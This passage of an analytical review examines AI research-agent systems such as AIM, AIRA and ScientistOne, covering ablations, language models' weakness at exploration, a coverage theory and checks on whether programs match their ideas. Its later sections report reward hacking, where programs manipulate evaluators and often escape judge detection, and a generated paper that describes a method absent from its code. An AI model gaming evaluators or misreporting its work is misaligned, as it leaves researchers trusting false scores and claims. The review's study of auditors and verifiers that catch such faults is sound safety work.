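Choi and colleagues also tested the value of these steps by removing or replacing them. The table shows the average scores on Flash Attention and the standard error of each gap, calculated from the errors they report.

| Version of AIM | Score | Gap to full AIM | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full AIM | 90.5 ± 0.8 | – | – |
| Predicted scores instead of ranks | 89.3 ± 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
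| No explicit choice to explore or exploit | 89.2 | 1.3 | not stated |
| No grouping | 89.0 ± 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| No ranking | 87.9 ± 1.2 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Neither grouping nor ranking | 85.9 ± 2.7 | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| Grouping by embeddings | 83.4 ± 2.8 | 7.1 | 2.9 |

Every change lowered the average, but none of the gaps for which Choi and colleagues report an error is more than two and a half times its standard error. The comparisons also share the same three runs of the full system, so if those runs were lucky, all six gaps are too large. Removing the ranking might matter less on other tasks, because Flash Attention is one of the two where the model's rankings agreed best with the results.

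Without grouping or ranking, AIM scored 85.9, about the same as ScientistOne's 86.2. This fits Choi and colleagues' view that these two steps produce much of AIM's lead on this task, though both averages are too uncertain to prove it.

The lowest score came from grouping the ideas by *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. A standard method called K-means put ideas with similar numbers into the same cluster, and the rest of AIM worked as before. The version with ranking but no grouping scored 5.6 points more. Bad groups may therefore be worse than no groups, which makes sense if the model judges an idea partly by how other ideas in its group scored. Choi and colleagues think that embeddings don't capture relationships specific to the task. For instance, two ideas can both mention AVX-512 even though one is about memory and the other about arithmetic. The method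 also chose the number of clusters automatically, and a poor choice could have contributed to the low score.

Asking for predicted scores instead of ranks lowered performance by only 1.2 points, less than the standard error. This experiment is too small to support Choi and colleagues' conclusion that language models are better at comparing ideas than at predicting their scores, though the conclusion may well be true.

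Even when the ideas were neither grouped nor ranked, the model still chose from a plain list rather than at random. The experiments therefore measure how much organizing the ideas helps, but not how much the model's judgement helps.

### Tests with a random choice for comparison

*AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's choices with random ones. It used AIRA, the program-searching system described earlier, which normally writes and runs one new program at each step. In the paper's version, AIRA writes 15 programs at each step and runs only one, which a language model selects by comparing the candidates in pairs, as in a knockout tournament. Qwen3.6-27B both wrote and judged the programs.

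They ran each version ten times on 20 machine-learning tasks, with 24 hours on one graphics processor per run. On a scale where 1 matches the best published result, random choice averaged 0.684 and the model's choices averaged 0.711. Another version, which let an agent try out simplified programs for five minutes before the model chose, averaged 0.729.

A perfect judge would also have fallen short of 1, with an average score of 0.748. Foster and colleagues calculated this by running all 15 candidates at every step, keeping the best and counting only the winner's computing time. The model captured about 40% of the possible gain by reading alone and about 70% with short trials. Both versions matched the final score of random choice after roughly 15 of the 24 hours. The advantage was not large. On a randomly chosen task, a run with either version beat a run without it about 59% of the time,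 and the 95% confidence interval only just excluded 50%.

In a separate experiment, Foster and colleagues measured the accuracy of the judgements directly. They took 1,000 pairs of programs from earlier runs, each pair started from the same parent, and asked models which program would lead to the better result. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro (the model behind AIM) were right between 64.7% and 67.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Five-minute trials raised the accuracy to 78.5%, and trials of up to four hours raised it to 84.0%. The pairs excluded near-ties, so accuracy on all pairs would be lower.

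AIM's correlation converts roughly to the same scale. Four clusters make six pairs, and a correlation of 0.71 means the model ordered between four and five of them correctly, or about 75%. That is better than the models did by reading programs and close to what they did with short trials, though the comparison is rough because the tasks are so different. Earlier tests in a cluster may work much like those trials, which would again suggest that AIM's accuracy comes largely from past scores.

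Using past scores well still takes skill. Foster and colleagues found that models judged better when they saw more earlier programs and their scores, and were right more often when their reasoning cited earlier results. In preliminary trials, they also found that models could not reliably forecast exact scores. This supports AIM's use of ranks better than the 1.2 points on Flash Attention do.

### Judging ideas in words

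Foster and colleagues' models could read the code of each candidate. AIM's model has only a description, so its task is probably harder.

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could tell which of two ideas from AI conference papers had done better on a set of benchmarks. The test used 1,585 pairs, each with at least one idea published after GPT-4.1's training data ended. Models without further training did about as well as guessing. GPT-4.1 chose correctly 51.9% of the time, even though it could look up related papers. After further training on 6,000 older pairs with known outcomes, it chose correctly 77% of the time.

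The strict scoring counted a model's answer as wrong if it changed when the two ideas swapped places, so an ordinary model's consistent answers may have been somewhat better than guesses. The models also dated from 2024 and early 2025. But training on this task, which AIM's model did not have, made a large difference. This suggests that models can learn to predict research results but don't automatically do it well.

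Human experts did no better. Wen and colleagues gave 45 of the pairs to language-processing researchers, and five researchers voted on each pair. The majority was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), while the trained system was right on 29 (64.4%). The size of the system's lead is uncertain with so few pairs, but the experts' result suggests that the task is hard for people too. The system also got 63.6% on unpublished ideas that researchers had already implemented, so its accuracy can't come only from memorized published results.

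Ideas written by language models may be especially hard to judge. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si and colleagues recruited 43 expert researchers to carry out randomly assigned ideas, some from experts and some from a language model. Reviewers rated each idea before and after the experiments. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the average overall rating fell by 1.98 for the model's ideas and by 0.63 for the experts' ideas. The model's ideas scored higher on expected effectiveness before the experiments (6.00 to 4.83) and slightly lower afterwards (4.13 to 4.78), though the later difference was not statistically significant.

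The model's ideas sounded better than they turned out to be, even to expert readers. AIM is partly protected because all its ideas come from a language model and it only has to rank them against one another. If every idea is overrated by the same amount, the order stays the same. The ranking suffers when some ideas are overrated much more than others, and a rule that favours specific, testable mechanisms could reward the ideas with the most convincing descriptions.

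Better tools for judging ideas exist, but they may be designed to predict what reviewers like rather than what a verifier will score. In *InnoEval*, Qiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) had models pick the better of two ideas from conference submissions, with the reviewers' decisions as the correct answers. Simple prompting was right on 46.5% of the easier pairs. Their own system, which searches papers, websites and code and then simulates several reviewers, was right on 80.8%.

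### Can a model decide when to explore?

The strongest criticism of letting a model explore comes from two members of AIM's team. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026) appeared in July, about two months before AIM. In its simplest experiment, a model chose one of two helpers to answer an arithmetic question, 50 times in a row. One helper was right 60% of the time and the other 50%. The model could see each helper's record and how often it had chosen each one.

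Fifty questions are too few to reliably identify the better helper, because the gap between the two is so small compared with the randomness in each answer. A sensible strategy would keep trying both for a while. GPT-4, GPT-5 and a small Qwen model instead typically settled on one within the first few questions and stayed with it, even when it was the worse one. An upper confidence bound algorithm mostly chose the better helper while still trying the other.

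More realistic experiments gave similar results. Ten copies of the small Qwen model each held one passage of text, and only two of the passages helped answer the question. The prompt asked the agents to balance exploration and exploitation, yet they did worse than agents that chose at random which copy to ask. A formula that added a bonus for uncertainty did clearly better than both. In another group, GPT-5 consulted the same small model in 294 of 297 interactions. Choi, Li and colleagues concluded that the failure "cannot be remedied through prompting alone".

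AIM nevertheless handles exploration through prompts. Unlike those agents, it tests each idea only once, so the model can't keep choosing the same idea, although it can stay in the same cluster. AIM also makes the model label every branch "explore" or "exploit". The only direct evidence that this labeling helps is the gain of 1.3 points on Flash Attention, which is weak support given how serious Choi, Li and colleagues considered the problem.

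*Failing to Explore* (2026) also found that simple explore-and-exploit rules beat language models on all its tasks, at every budget. In one task, the models had to find the highest point of a hidden landscape by choosing places and asking for their height. They often found a small hill early and used most of their remaining questions around it.

Other results are more encouraging for AIM. *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on grid maps, where they had to find objects and reach them in a certain order. The objects had meaningless names, so general knowledge didn't help. An exploration error was a move, such as going in circles on explored ground, that no reasonable strategy would include when the model needed to look for something new. These errors accounted for about 95% of the variation in success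 between models, while exploitation errors accounted for almost none. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model used in AIM, succeeded every time.

Prompts mattered here too. Telling GPT-4.1 to prioritize exploration raised its success rate from 63% to 80%. Giving it a structured summary of what it had found so far helped more, raising the rate to 93%. AIM's list of clusters, with the number of tests and the best score in each, is a similar summary.

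In a map search, visiting a square shows for certain what is there. Searching among ideas is harder in this respect, because one bad score may be the fault of the code. Park and colleagues' results show that a good model can search new places systematically, but not that it can tell when a failed direction deserves another try. The helpers experiment is closer to that problem, and even GPT-5 did badly in it.

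Combining a model with a formula may work better than using either alone. In *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, Harris and Slivkins (2025) found that models were worse than simple linear regression at using past results to pick the best option. But models did help by suggesting good options to try when there were very many with meaningful descriptions. Choi and colleagues didn't test a combination in AIM, but a formula could choose the cluster from its scores and number of tests, and the model could then choose an idea within it.

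In the data-selection example, an upper confidence bound would have chosen the same cluster first as the model did, whatever the value of its constant, because the metadata cluster had both the highest average score and the fewest tests. But the formula couldn't have chosen among the six untested ideas in that cluster, because they had no scores. Two of those ideas ended up 25.8 points apart.

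## When does trying more distinct ideas help?

If a model can't reliably pick the best idea in advance, a search can make up for this by testing many different ones. But every extra idea leaves less of the budget for improving the others. Choi and colleagues argue mathematically that the extra breadth helps most when a task has many plausible research directions but only a few good ones.

### Counting directions

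The argument starts with a measure of how broadly a search has looked. *Semantic coverage* is the number of distinct research directions among the programs a search has tested. Suppose a system tests four programs for Flash Attention, three of which use tiling with different tile sizes, while the fourth speeds up the exponentials. The system has tested four programs, but its coverage is only two. In symbols,

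$$C(\mathcal{E})=\big|\{\pi(z):z\in\mathcal{E}\}\big|$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of tested programs and $\pi(z)$ is the direction that program $z$ belongs to.

Choi and colleagues make three assumptions:

1. Every program belongs to exactly one direction, and the number of directions is finite.
2. The solver can turn any chosen idea into a program that really carries it out.
3. Before the search tests anything, all directions are equally likely to be among the good ones. Finding that some are poor gives no hint about which of the others are good.

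The first assumption doesn't fit real programs very well. A fast attention program usually combines tiling, AVX-512 instructions and quick exponentials, and more than a third of the new ideas in AIM are deliberate combinations. The second assumption fails whenever a solver departs from its idea. The third assumption conflicts with the purpose of AIM's ranking step.

### The first proposition

The first proposition is that a search with $N$ executions reaches the highest possible coverage if it uses each execution on a different idea. This follows because each program belongs to one direction, so $N$ programs can cover at most $N$ directions. The search reaches this maximum if the $N$ ideas are all different and every program carries out its idea.

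This means only that $N$ tests cover at most $N$ ideas. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a search over programs could reach the same coverage if its programs all took different approaches. They see control as the advantage of idea-driven search, because the system can choose different ideas before any solver writes code.

But program search has its own ways to control breadth, such as AlphaEvolve's cells and islands. In the comparison by Zou and colleagues, AlphaEvolve's open-source version, OpenEvolve, had the highest number of distinct solution families per program run, ahead of both idea-driven systems, although its programs stayed closest to the starting code.

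### The second proposition

The second proposition is more useful, because it relates coverage to the chance of success. Suppose a task has $K$ distinct directions. The value of a direction is the score of the best program that anyone could write for it, and a direction is near-best if its value is within a chosen margin of the highest. If $G$ of the $K$ directions are near-best, a search that covers $C$ of them includes at least one near-best direction with probability

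$$P(C)=1-\frac{\binom{K-G}{C}}{\binom{K}{C}}$$

The proof multiplies the chances of missing. With 100 directions, 5 of them near-best, the first test misses with probability 95/100. If it does, 99 directions remain and 94 of them are poor, so the second test misses with probability 94/99. After $C$ tests, the probability that all of them have missed is

$$\prod_{i=0}^{C-1}\frac{K-G-i}{K-i}$$

which equals the ratio of binomial coefficients above. For 25 tests, it comes to 0.23, so the chance of including a near-best direction is 0.77.

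A simpler rule follows from the same product. Each factor is at most $1-G/K$, which in turn is at most $e^{-G/K}$, so the probability of missing every time is at most $e^{-CG/K}$. To keep this below a small number $\delta$, it is enough that

$$C\ge\frac{K}{G}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}$$

For the same 25 tests, this rule guarantees a probability of 0.71, slightly less than the exact 0.77.

The ratio $K/G$ measures how rare good directions are. If one direction in 20 is near-best, the rule gives about 14 directions for a 50% chance of success, 46 for 90% and 60 for 95%. The exact number depends on the total number of directions.

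| Chance of success | Simple rule, $K/G=20$ | Exact, 5 good directions in 100 | Exact, 1 good direction in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14 | 13 | 10 |
| 90% | 46 | 37 | 18 |
| 95% | 60 | 45 | 19 |

The rule can't be followed when there are only 20 directions, because it requires 46 or 60 different ones. Choi and colleagues note that it applies only where the number is feasible.

They conclude that idea-driven search can help most on tasks with a high $K/G$. When the ratio is low, almost any direction will do, and code quality probably matters more.

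### What the theory leaves out

The most important omission is the number of executions it takes to develop an idea. The first proposition describes a search that uses each execution on a new idea, but AIM gives each idea 12 executions, so 300 executions cover at most 25 ideas.

If 5 of 100 directions are good, giving each idea 6 executions instead of 12 would allow 50 ideas and raise the chance of including a good one from 77% to 97%. Giving each idea 30 executions would allow only 10 ideas and lower the chance to 42%. Less work per idea always improves this chance, but a direction counts as near-best because of its best possible program, and a solver may not get anywhere near that program in 6 executions. If the first attempt at the best direction scores 45 points, the search still counts as successful in the theory, but a real system would probably abandon the direction.

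Choi and colleagues respond that practical systems lie between two extremes: trying a new idea with every execution and refining a single program throughout. AIM is a hybrid of the two. They think the right balance depends on the task, and they suggest that future systems adjust it during a run, which AIM's equal branches don't allow.

This is sensible, but it means the theory doesn't explain AIM's design. Neither proposition shows whether 12 executions per idea is better than 6 or 30.

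The third assumption is that all untested directions are equally likely to be good. If this is true, ranking them is no better than choosing at random. AIM ranks its ideas and updates the ranking using earlier results, which can help only if the assumption is false.

A modest ability to predict which directions are good can save many tests. Suppose a model discards 50 of the 100 directions and keeps four of the five good ones. Testing 25 of the remaining 50 then has a 95% chance of including a good direction, up from 77% without the model. Alternatively, 15 tests would be enough for a 77% chance. If the model keeps only one of the five good directions, 25 tests will find it only half the time. AIM's rankings of clusters contain some information, so the formula probably understates AIM's chances, but by an unknown amount.

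The results also depend on what counts as a direction. Choi and colleagues argue that the number of ideas is finite because there are only finitely many texts of limited length. By that standard, 32-by-32 tiles and 64-by-64 tiles are different ideas. But the second proposition requires "materially distinct" directions. In one Flash Attention run, AIM's tests covered seven themes, so its coverage was seven if each theme counts as a direction, and up to 25 if each idea does.

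Choi and colleagues don't estimate $K$ or $G$ for any of their tasks. They describe Flash Attention as a task with many directions but few that give large speedups. Yet in the run described earlier, all five first-round ideas easily beat the human reference, and three of the next four did better still. These ideas aren't a random sample, because the model had picked most of them as the most promising, but the results are still hard to reconcile with the claim that few directions work well.

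### How widely the systems searched

To compare how widely the systems explored, Choi and colleagues embedded every program from each run, including intermediate versions. They projected the embeddings onto two dimensions and measured the area of the smallest convex shape containing all of a run's points. On Flash Attention, idea-driven systems generally covered much larger areas than systems that search over programs. The gap was considerably smaller on Radix Sort, where the main algorithm is largely fixed.

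An area like this can grow a lot because of one unusual program, and it tends to grow as a system writes more programs. Choi and colleagues therefore also calculated the average cosine distance between all pairs of programs from a run:

$$D=\frac{1}{\binom{n}{2}}\sum_{i<j}\big(1-\cos(e_i,e_j)\big)$$

Here $n$ is the number of programs and $e_i$ is the embedding of program $i$. The distance between two programs is 0 if their embeddings point in the same direction and increases as the programs become less alike. The table shows these averages next to the systems' scores. The scores for Arbor are from its three-level version.

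| System | Distance, Flash Attention | Score | Distance, Radix Sort | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | 0.115 | 90.5 | 0.060 | 69.5 |
| ScientistOne | 0.120 | 86.2 | 0.066 | 68.7 |
| Arbor | 0.040 | 77.2 | 0.068 | 58.2 |
| AIRA (MCTS) | 0.031 | 77.9 | 0.034 | 61.3 |
| AdaEvolve | 0.030 | 85.3 | 0.050 | 62.4 |
| EvoX | 0.015 | 55.9 | 0.039 | 55.5 |

On Flash Attention, AIM and ScientistOne had the two highest scores, and their programs were almost four times as spread out as those of AIRA and AdaEvolve. But ScientistOne scored lower than AIM even though its programs were slightly more spread out, and AdaEvolve came within about a point of ScientistOne despite its much narrower spread. On Radix Sort, Arbor's programs were the most spread out, but it had the second-lowest score in the table.

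Across the six systems, the rank correlation between distance and score is 0.71 on Flash Attention and 0.26 on Radix Sort. The theory predicts a difference in this direction, but neither correlation is strong evidence. With only six systems, a correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the usual threshold.

AIM's lead over program search is also mixed evidence. AIM beat the best program-search system by 5.2 points on Flash Attention and 2.8 on Radix Sort, which fits the theory. But its lead over AdaEvolve, the best program-search system on Flash Attention, was larger on Radix Sort (7.1 points) than on Flash Attention (5.2).

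These distances also probably don't measure the variety of ideas. In AIM, every solver starts without the best program so far, so two solvers with nearly the same idea will still write different code. In AdaEvolve, most new programs are edited copies of earlier ones, so much of the text stays the same even when an edit introduces a new approach. Arbor's result on Flash Attention supports this explanation. Arbor searches over ideas, but its executors start from the best program so far, and its spread was close to that of the systems that search over programs. Comparing descriptions of the methods, without the code, would be a better test.

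### Does variety improve results?

The best experiment on this question changed the variety of ideas and kept the rest of the system as similar as possible. Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025), in *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*, tested two versions of AIRA on 22 Kaggle competitions, with ten runs of each. AIRA's prompt normally asks for a different approach in each of its first five drafts and shows the model what it has already proposed. The low-variety prompt asked for similar ideas instead.

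The share of attempts that won a medal fell by 6.9 percentage points for one version of AIRA and 8.4 for the other. But about half of the drop came from two competitions on converting written text into its spoken form. In these, the low-variety agents kept trying to use the same language model, T5, and running out of time. The ordinary agents sometimes failed with T5 too, but they had other approaches to fall back on.

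Variety helped here largely because the agent couldn't carry out one of the ideas, whereas Choi and colleagues' theory assumes that a solver can carry out every idea. Having other ideas to fall back on should matter less as coding agents improve, and this experiment used DeepSeek R1, a model from early 2025. Audran-Reiss and colleagues expect that variety will then matter more as a way to find better approaches, but their experiment couldn't test this separately.

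They also analysed 11,000 runs with six language models on all 75 competitions in MLE-bench. They measured variety by the entropy of the model types an agent planned to use,

$$H=-\sum_j p_j\log_2 p_j$$

where $p_j$ is the share of initial ideas that use type $j$. If every idea uses the same type, $H$ is 0, and if the ideas are split evenly among eight types, it is 3. Agents with more variety won more medals, with a correlation of 0.57. However, the agents fell into two groups, with stronger language models in one and weaker models in the other. A stronger model may simply both suggest more approaches and write better code, so the controlled experiment is better evidence that variety itself helps.

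Making a model's output more random doesn't seem to be enough to improve results. Audran-Reiss and colleagues also varied the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, and the medal rate stayed about the same.

Across their 324 runs, Zou and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.012) between the number of distinct solution families, relative to the number of valid programs, and the final improvement. Runs tended to do slightly better when they moved far from the starting program (0.115) and slightly worse when they spread out across many kinds of change (−0.140).

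These figures combine tasks with very different scales, which could hide a modest benefit of variety within each task. Typical improvements were above 0.8 on one task and below 0.02 on another. However, in an earlier version of the benchmark, from October 2025, Zou and colleagues found that more varied exploration went with better performance on five tasks. Among agents that used the same language model, the more varied ones also tended to do better.

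The newer version gives some evidence that the value of breadth depends on the task. Autoresearch, which keeps only changes that raise the score, came first on tasks where many small changes help, but sixth on tasks where few do. Zou and colleagues then built AdaptiveSearch, which starts the same way and switches to several parallel branches once the score stops rising. It averaged 0.208, against about 0.19 for AI Scientist-v2 and Autoresearch, and was among the top two on both kinds of task.

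The lead is small, and Zou and colleagues divided the tasks into two kinds only after seeing the results. Still, AdaptiveSearch doesn't require knowing in advance how rare good directions are, which Choi and colleagues' theory doesn't provide. A similar rule could give AIM's solvers more executions while their scores are rising and move on to new ideas when the scores stop rising. It would also suit tasks like data selection, where AdaEvolve's steady refinement beat AIM.

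### Can language models supply enough different ideas?

A search can't test a good direction that nobody proposes. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) compared papers by human researchers with 219,655 ideas from five agent frameworks and five language models. The ideas covered 155 research areas, from medicine to economics. Each framework received five published papers and was asked for something new.

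Within a research area, the average cosine distance between ideas was 0.554, compared with 0.599 between human papers. The ideas were also closer to the papers they started from, at an average distance of 0.322, compared with 0.410 for later human papers that cited the same papers. The frameworks had explicitly prompted for novelty, in one case for ideas "unlike anything seen before".

A larger model didn't produce more varied ideas. GPT-5.4's ideas were 0.518 apart on average, the lowest of the five models. Combining sources helped a little. Ideas from different models were 0.570 apart on average and ideas from different frameworks 0.572, both still below the human figure.

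These were proposals for scientific papers, and Tang and Yang didn't test whether they would work. Many people wrote the human papers, so some extra variety is expected. The result still matters for AIM because Gemini 3.1 Pro writes all of AIM's new ideas during a run, so ten more ideas may add fewer than ten distinct directions.

Proposing more ideas also adds little if most of them are weak. *IDEAgent* (2026) therefore uses a measure called Yield, the size of the largest set of ideas that all pass a quality threshold and differ from one another. If a system proposes ten ideas, of which six are good but four of those are versions of tiling, its Yield is three. *IDEAgent*'s system compares each new idea with finished, earlier and rejected ones, and repairs weak ideas instead of dropping them. Over 32 computer science topics, its Yield was 3.89 times that of the best competing system. This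 shows that better management can produce more ideas that are both good and different, but not that their programs would score higher, because Yield measures only the ideas.

*Budgeted Subset Refinement for Execution-Aware LLM Research Ideation* (2026) also found that generating and ranking ideas produced no strong, non-duplicate ideas. The ideas had to be improved first, and improving four different ones was often more useful than improving four similar ones. Part of this advantage comes from the paper's scoring, which gives no credit for a second good idea that resembles the first. AIM counts only the best score, so a near-copy of the best idea is still a gain if it scores two points higher.

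In experiments that did score programs, the most unusual ideas rarely scored highest. *Heuresis* (2026) compared six search strategies in 3,222 scored runs on language model training, reinforcement learning and making models forget information. The strategies could make ideas more varied or more novel, but they didn't find ideas that were both more novel and better. No idea was rated "Original", and of the few with only minor similarity to earlier work, just one reached the top ten by score. For AIM's tasks, covering several known techniques is probably more useful than looking for something completely new.

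Background reading can also affect variety, but the effect differs by field. *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026) compared ideas written with and without related papers. All five ways of choosing papers made ideas better but less varied for scientific and cognitive applications, and more varied but worse for reinforcement learning. Ideas based on different sets of papers also varied more than ideas based on the same set. AIM uses one research brief for the whole run, so giving the model a different brief for some of its new ideas would be an easy way to add variety.

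## Does the program test the idea it was given?

The theory behind AIM assumes that a solver carries out the idea it receives, but the scoring does not ensure this. The verifier runs the program and never reads the idea. A program that solves the task in a completely different way gets its full score, and AIM would record that score under the wrong idea.

Suppose an idea for Flash Attention is to keep the standard exponential function, but the solver uses a faster approximation and its program scores 85 points. AIM then treats the score as evidence that the standard function works well. The idea's cluster moves up the ranking, and the Expand step adds new ideas that also keep the standard function. If two of these go to solvers in the next round, the mistake uses up 24 more executions. Such mistakes do the most damage when the program scores well, because AIM builds on its best results.

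Arbor tries to prevent this by forbidding executors to change their hypothesis. AIM lets the solver finish and then checks what it wrote.

### What the Solution Auditor does

The Solution Auditor is a language model that examines each finished branch. It reads the task description, the idea, the solver's final code and the evaluator's output. It then looks for four faults, each with its own flag.

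| Flag | What is wrong | What AIM does |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | the program does nothing, returns constants or copies the baseline | discards the result |
| Task mismatch | the idea, and therefore the program, solves a different problem, such as an approximate version of an exact task | discards the result |
| Reward hacking | the program gets its score by manipulating the evaluator | discards the result |
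| Idea mismatch | the program doesn't implement the idea | keeps the score and rewrites the idea |

The auditor returns a verdict, any flags, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a paragraph of reasons. A discarded result isn't used as evidence about its idea or to produce lessons, but its executions still count against the budget. In a run with 25 branches and 300 executions, each discarded branch wastes 4% of the budget.

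If the program's only fault is an idea mismatch, the auditor writes a new idea that describes what the program does. AIM adds this idea to the pool and attaches the score and the lessons to it. If the program also has one of the other three faults, AIM discards the result.

The prompt defines an idea mismatch as a program that "ignores the proposed idea and implements something unrelated". In both examples that Choi and colleagues published, however, the program implemented much of its idea. The auditor was therefore stricter than the prompt required, and it is unclear how much of an idea a program has to implement to pass.

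### Two rewritten ideas

Both examples come from Flash Attention. The first idea combined 64-by-64 tiles and AVX-512 instructions with the standard exponential function. Fast attention programs often replace that function with a short polynomial that gives nearly the same values. The stated reason for keeping the standard function was that the polynomial would compete with the main calculation for arithmetic units and slow it down.

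The solver's program had the tiles and the AVX-512 instructions, but it used the polynomial instead of the standard function. The auditor flagged an idea mismatch with a confidence of 1.0 and rewrote the idea to propose the polynomial. Choi and colleagues write that without this correction, the best-supported claim in the run would have been that the standard function beats the polynomial, "the opposite of what was tested".

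The solver may instead have followed the plan in the original idea, which was to write both versions and compare their speeds, and kept the polynomial because it was faster. In that case, the hypothesis was wrong.

An auditor with only the final code can't distinguish a solver that ignored an idea from one that tested it and found something better. Choi and colleagues list a record of the branch's executions among the auditor's inputs, but their published prompt has no place for one. If the solver did test the idea and find something better, that is a useful negative result. The rewritten idea doesn't mention it, though a separate lesson might still preserve it.

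The second idea used AVX-512 registers, which hold 16 numbers each. A processor can quickly add two registers position by position, but adding up the numbers within one register, called a horizontal sum, is slower. The idea was to give each position its own query, an item that attention compares with all the others, so that 16 totals would build up side by side and the program wouldn't need any horizontal sums.

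The solver arranged the data differently, and its program still used horizontal sums. The program did include a polynomial for the exponentials, a secondary part of the idea. The auditor again flagged a mismatch with a confidence of 1.0. The auditor's new idea kept the polynomial and described the horizontal operations. Anyone who read the score next to the original idea would have concluded that removing horizontal sums made the program fast, even though the program still used them.

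The auditor's descriptions of this program differ slightly. In the verdict, the program processes one query at a time against 64 keys (the items it compares the query with), but in the rewritten idea it processes four queries. At least one of these descriptions is imprecise. The error may be harmless, but Expand uses the rewritten idea as the starting point for new ones.

The two original ideas differed in how they handled exponentials and arranged the data, yet both programs used AVX-512 instructions, 64-by-64 blocks and a polynomial. If solvers often return to a familiar design, AIM tests fewer directions than it selects. Rewriting the ideas makes this visible in the pool, but it doesn't recover the lost variety.

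### How strong is the evidence for the auditor?

Removing the auditor lowered AIM's average score on Flash Attention by 2.9 points, from 90.5 to 87.6, the second-largest drop among AIM's four main parts. Two other reduced versions had standard errors of 1.2 points on this task. If the version without the auditor had a similar error, the drop is about twice its standard error, which suggests but does not prove that the auditor helps.

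This experiment changed several things at once. The reduced version kept flagged results as evidence, left mismatched ideas as they were, and ignored the flags when it computed the final score. The experiment therefore can't show whether discarding flagged results or rewriting ideas mattered more. A version that discards flagged results but never rewrites ideas would help answer this.

Choi and colleagues also report that the share of programs flagged for an idea mismatch fell sharply after the auditor rewrote the ideas. This is weak evidence, because the auditor wrote each new idea to fit the code and then judged whether the two matched, so a drop was to be expected.

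The AIM paper uses the same result to defend its theory's assumption that a solver can faithfully carry out any idea it receives. But rewriting an idea afterwards only gives AIM a more accurate record of what the solver did. It doesn't make the solver better at following the next idea.

The auditor has no error rate checked by people. An engineer could read 100 programs alongside their original ideas and decide which ones match. Comparing these decisions with the auditor's would show how many mismatches it misses and how many faithful programs it wrongly flags. A confidence of 1.0 means little until someone has checked how often the auditor is right when it reports that number.

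Rewriting also means that the original hypothesis may never be tested, which the scores don't show. In the published pseudocode, the original idea stays in the pool without a score, so AIM could choose it again, but nothing gives it priority over the many other untested ideas. This hardly matters to a user who only wants a fast program, but a researcher who wants to know whether horizontal sums are the bottleneck has used up a branch without getting an answer.

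A simple improvement would be to keep the score with the rewritten idea and mark the original as still untested. The model could then decide whether the original was worth another branch.

### Safeguards in other systems

AutoLab has strong protection against cheating, but its safeguards don't address idea mismatch. Besides the sealed verifier, protected files and search for loopholes described earlier, AutoLab has a correctness test for its machine-learning tasks, which a program must pass before its performance counts. The test's inputs come from a different distribution than anything the agent sees while working. When Xu and colleagues found a new way of cheating in an agent's run, they repaired the verifier and rechecked the affected tasks.

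AutoLab's checks protect the score, and a correct and fast program deserves its score whichever idea inspired it. Only AIM's auditor, therefore, checks whether the program tests the idea it was given. The auditor also checks for reward hacking, in addition to AutoLab's own checks. In the main experiments, the solver and the auditor both used Gemini 3.1 Pro, so they could miss the same problems.

ScientistOne checks a different link, the one between a paper's claims and their sources. Meng and colleagues designed it around a standard they call Chain-of-Evidence, which requires every claim to trace back to a recorded source. A number must trace back to an experiment log, a citation to a real publication, and a description of a method to the code. A conclusion must follow from claims that are already supported in this way. Before ScientistOne finishes a paper, its Claim Verifier compares the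 claims with their sources, and a language model corrects or removes any claim that fails.

Meng and colleagues audited 75 papers from five systems. Several language-model judges compared each paper's description of its method with its code, and the majority decided whether the two matched. They matched in 14 of 15 papers from ScientistOne, 12 from AI-Researcher, 5 each from DeepScientist and AI Scientist-v2, and 3 from AutoResearchClaw. The figure for AI Scientist-v2 is partly due to how the team had to adapt it to these tasks.

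One AutoResearchClaw paper shows why a correct score isn't enough. It reported 3,311 on the transaction-scheduling task, and reruns of its program averaged 3,214, only 3% less. But the paper described a fast way of estimating costs that wasn't in the code, which ran the full simulator every time. Anyone who built on the described method would have been relying on something nobody had tested.

ScientistOne's check compares the code with the finished paper, whereas AIM's auditor compares the code with the idea the solver was given. If a solver abandons its idea and the paper accurately describes the new method, the paper passes ScientistOne's check, so that check couldn't replace AIM's auditor.

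The audit also gives some indication of how reliable such judges are. Programs from three systems, including ScientistOne, exploited the same weakness in one task's evaluator. A majority of the five judges flagged one program, but only two flagged another and one flagged the third, so those two passed. AIM relies on a single verdict. If its auditor were like one of these judges, it would have missed each of those two programs more often than not. This is only one kind of cheating, and AIM's prompt is different, but the result is a good reason to measure the auditor's errors. Meng and colleagues had people check every flagged problem with scores, rules and references, but only a sample of the judgments about methods and code. They acknowledge that their audit certainly misses some failures.

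A third system repairs the experiment instead of the idea. *EviGraph* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that keeps its research in a graph linking each hypothesis to an experiment, the experiment to a finding, and the finding to a claim. If an experiment doesn't test its hypothesis, the agent redesigns the experiment and redoes everything that depended on it. If the repair creates more weak points or breaks a sound chain, the agent returns to an earlier version.

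EviGraph's approach keeps the original question open but requires another experiment. In AIM, a new attempt would take another branch of 12 executions, whereas rewriting the idea takes none. Rewriting is reasonable when the goal is the best score within a fixed budget, but EviGraph's approach is better for finding out whether a hypothesis is true.

EviGraph's results also show how hard it is to support claims with evidence. It adequately supported only 37.85% of its claims, and the strongest competing system supported 27%. The consistency of its reported data was much higher, at 87.73%.

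### How often do agents depart from their plans?

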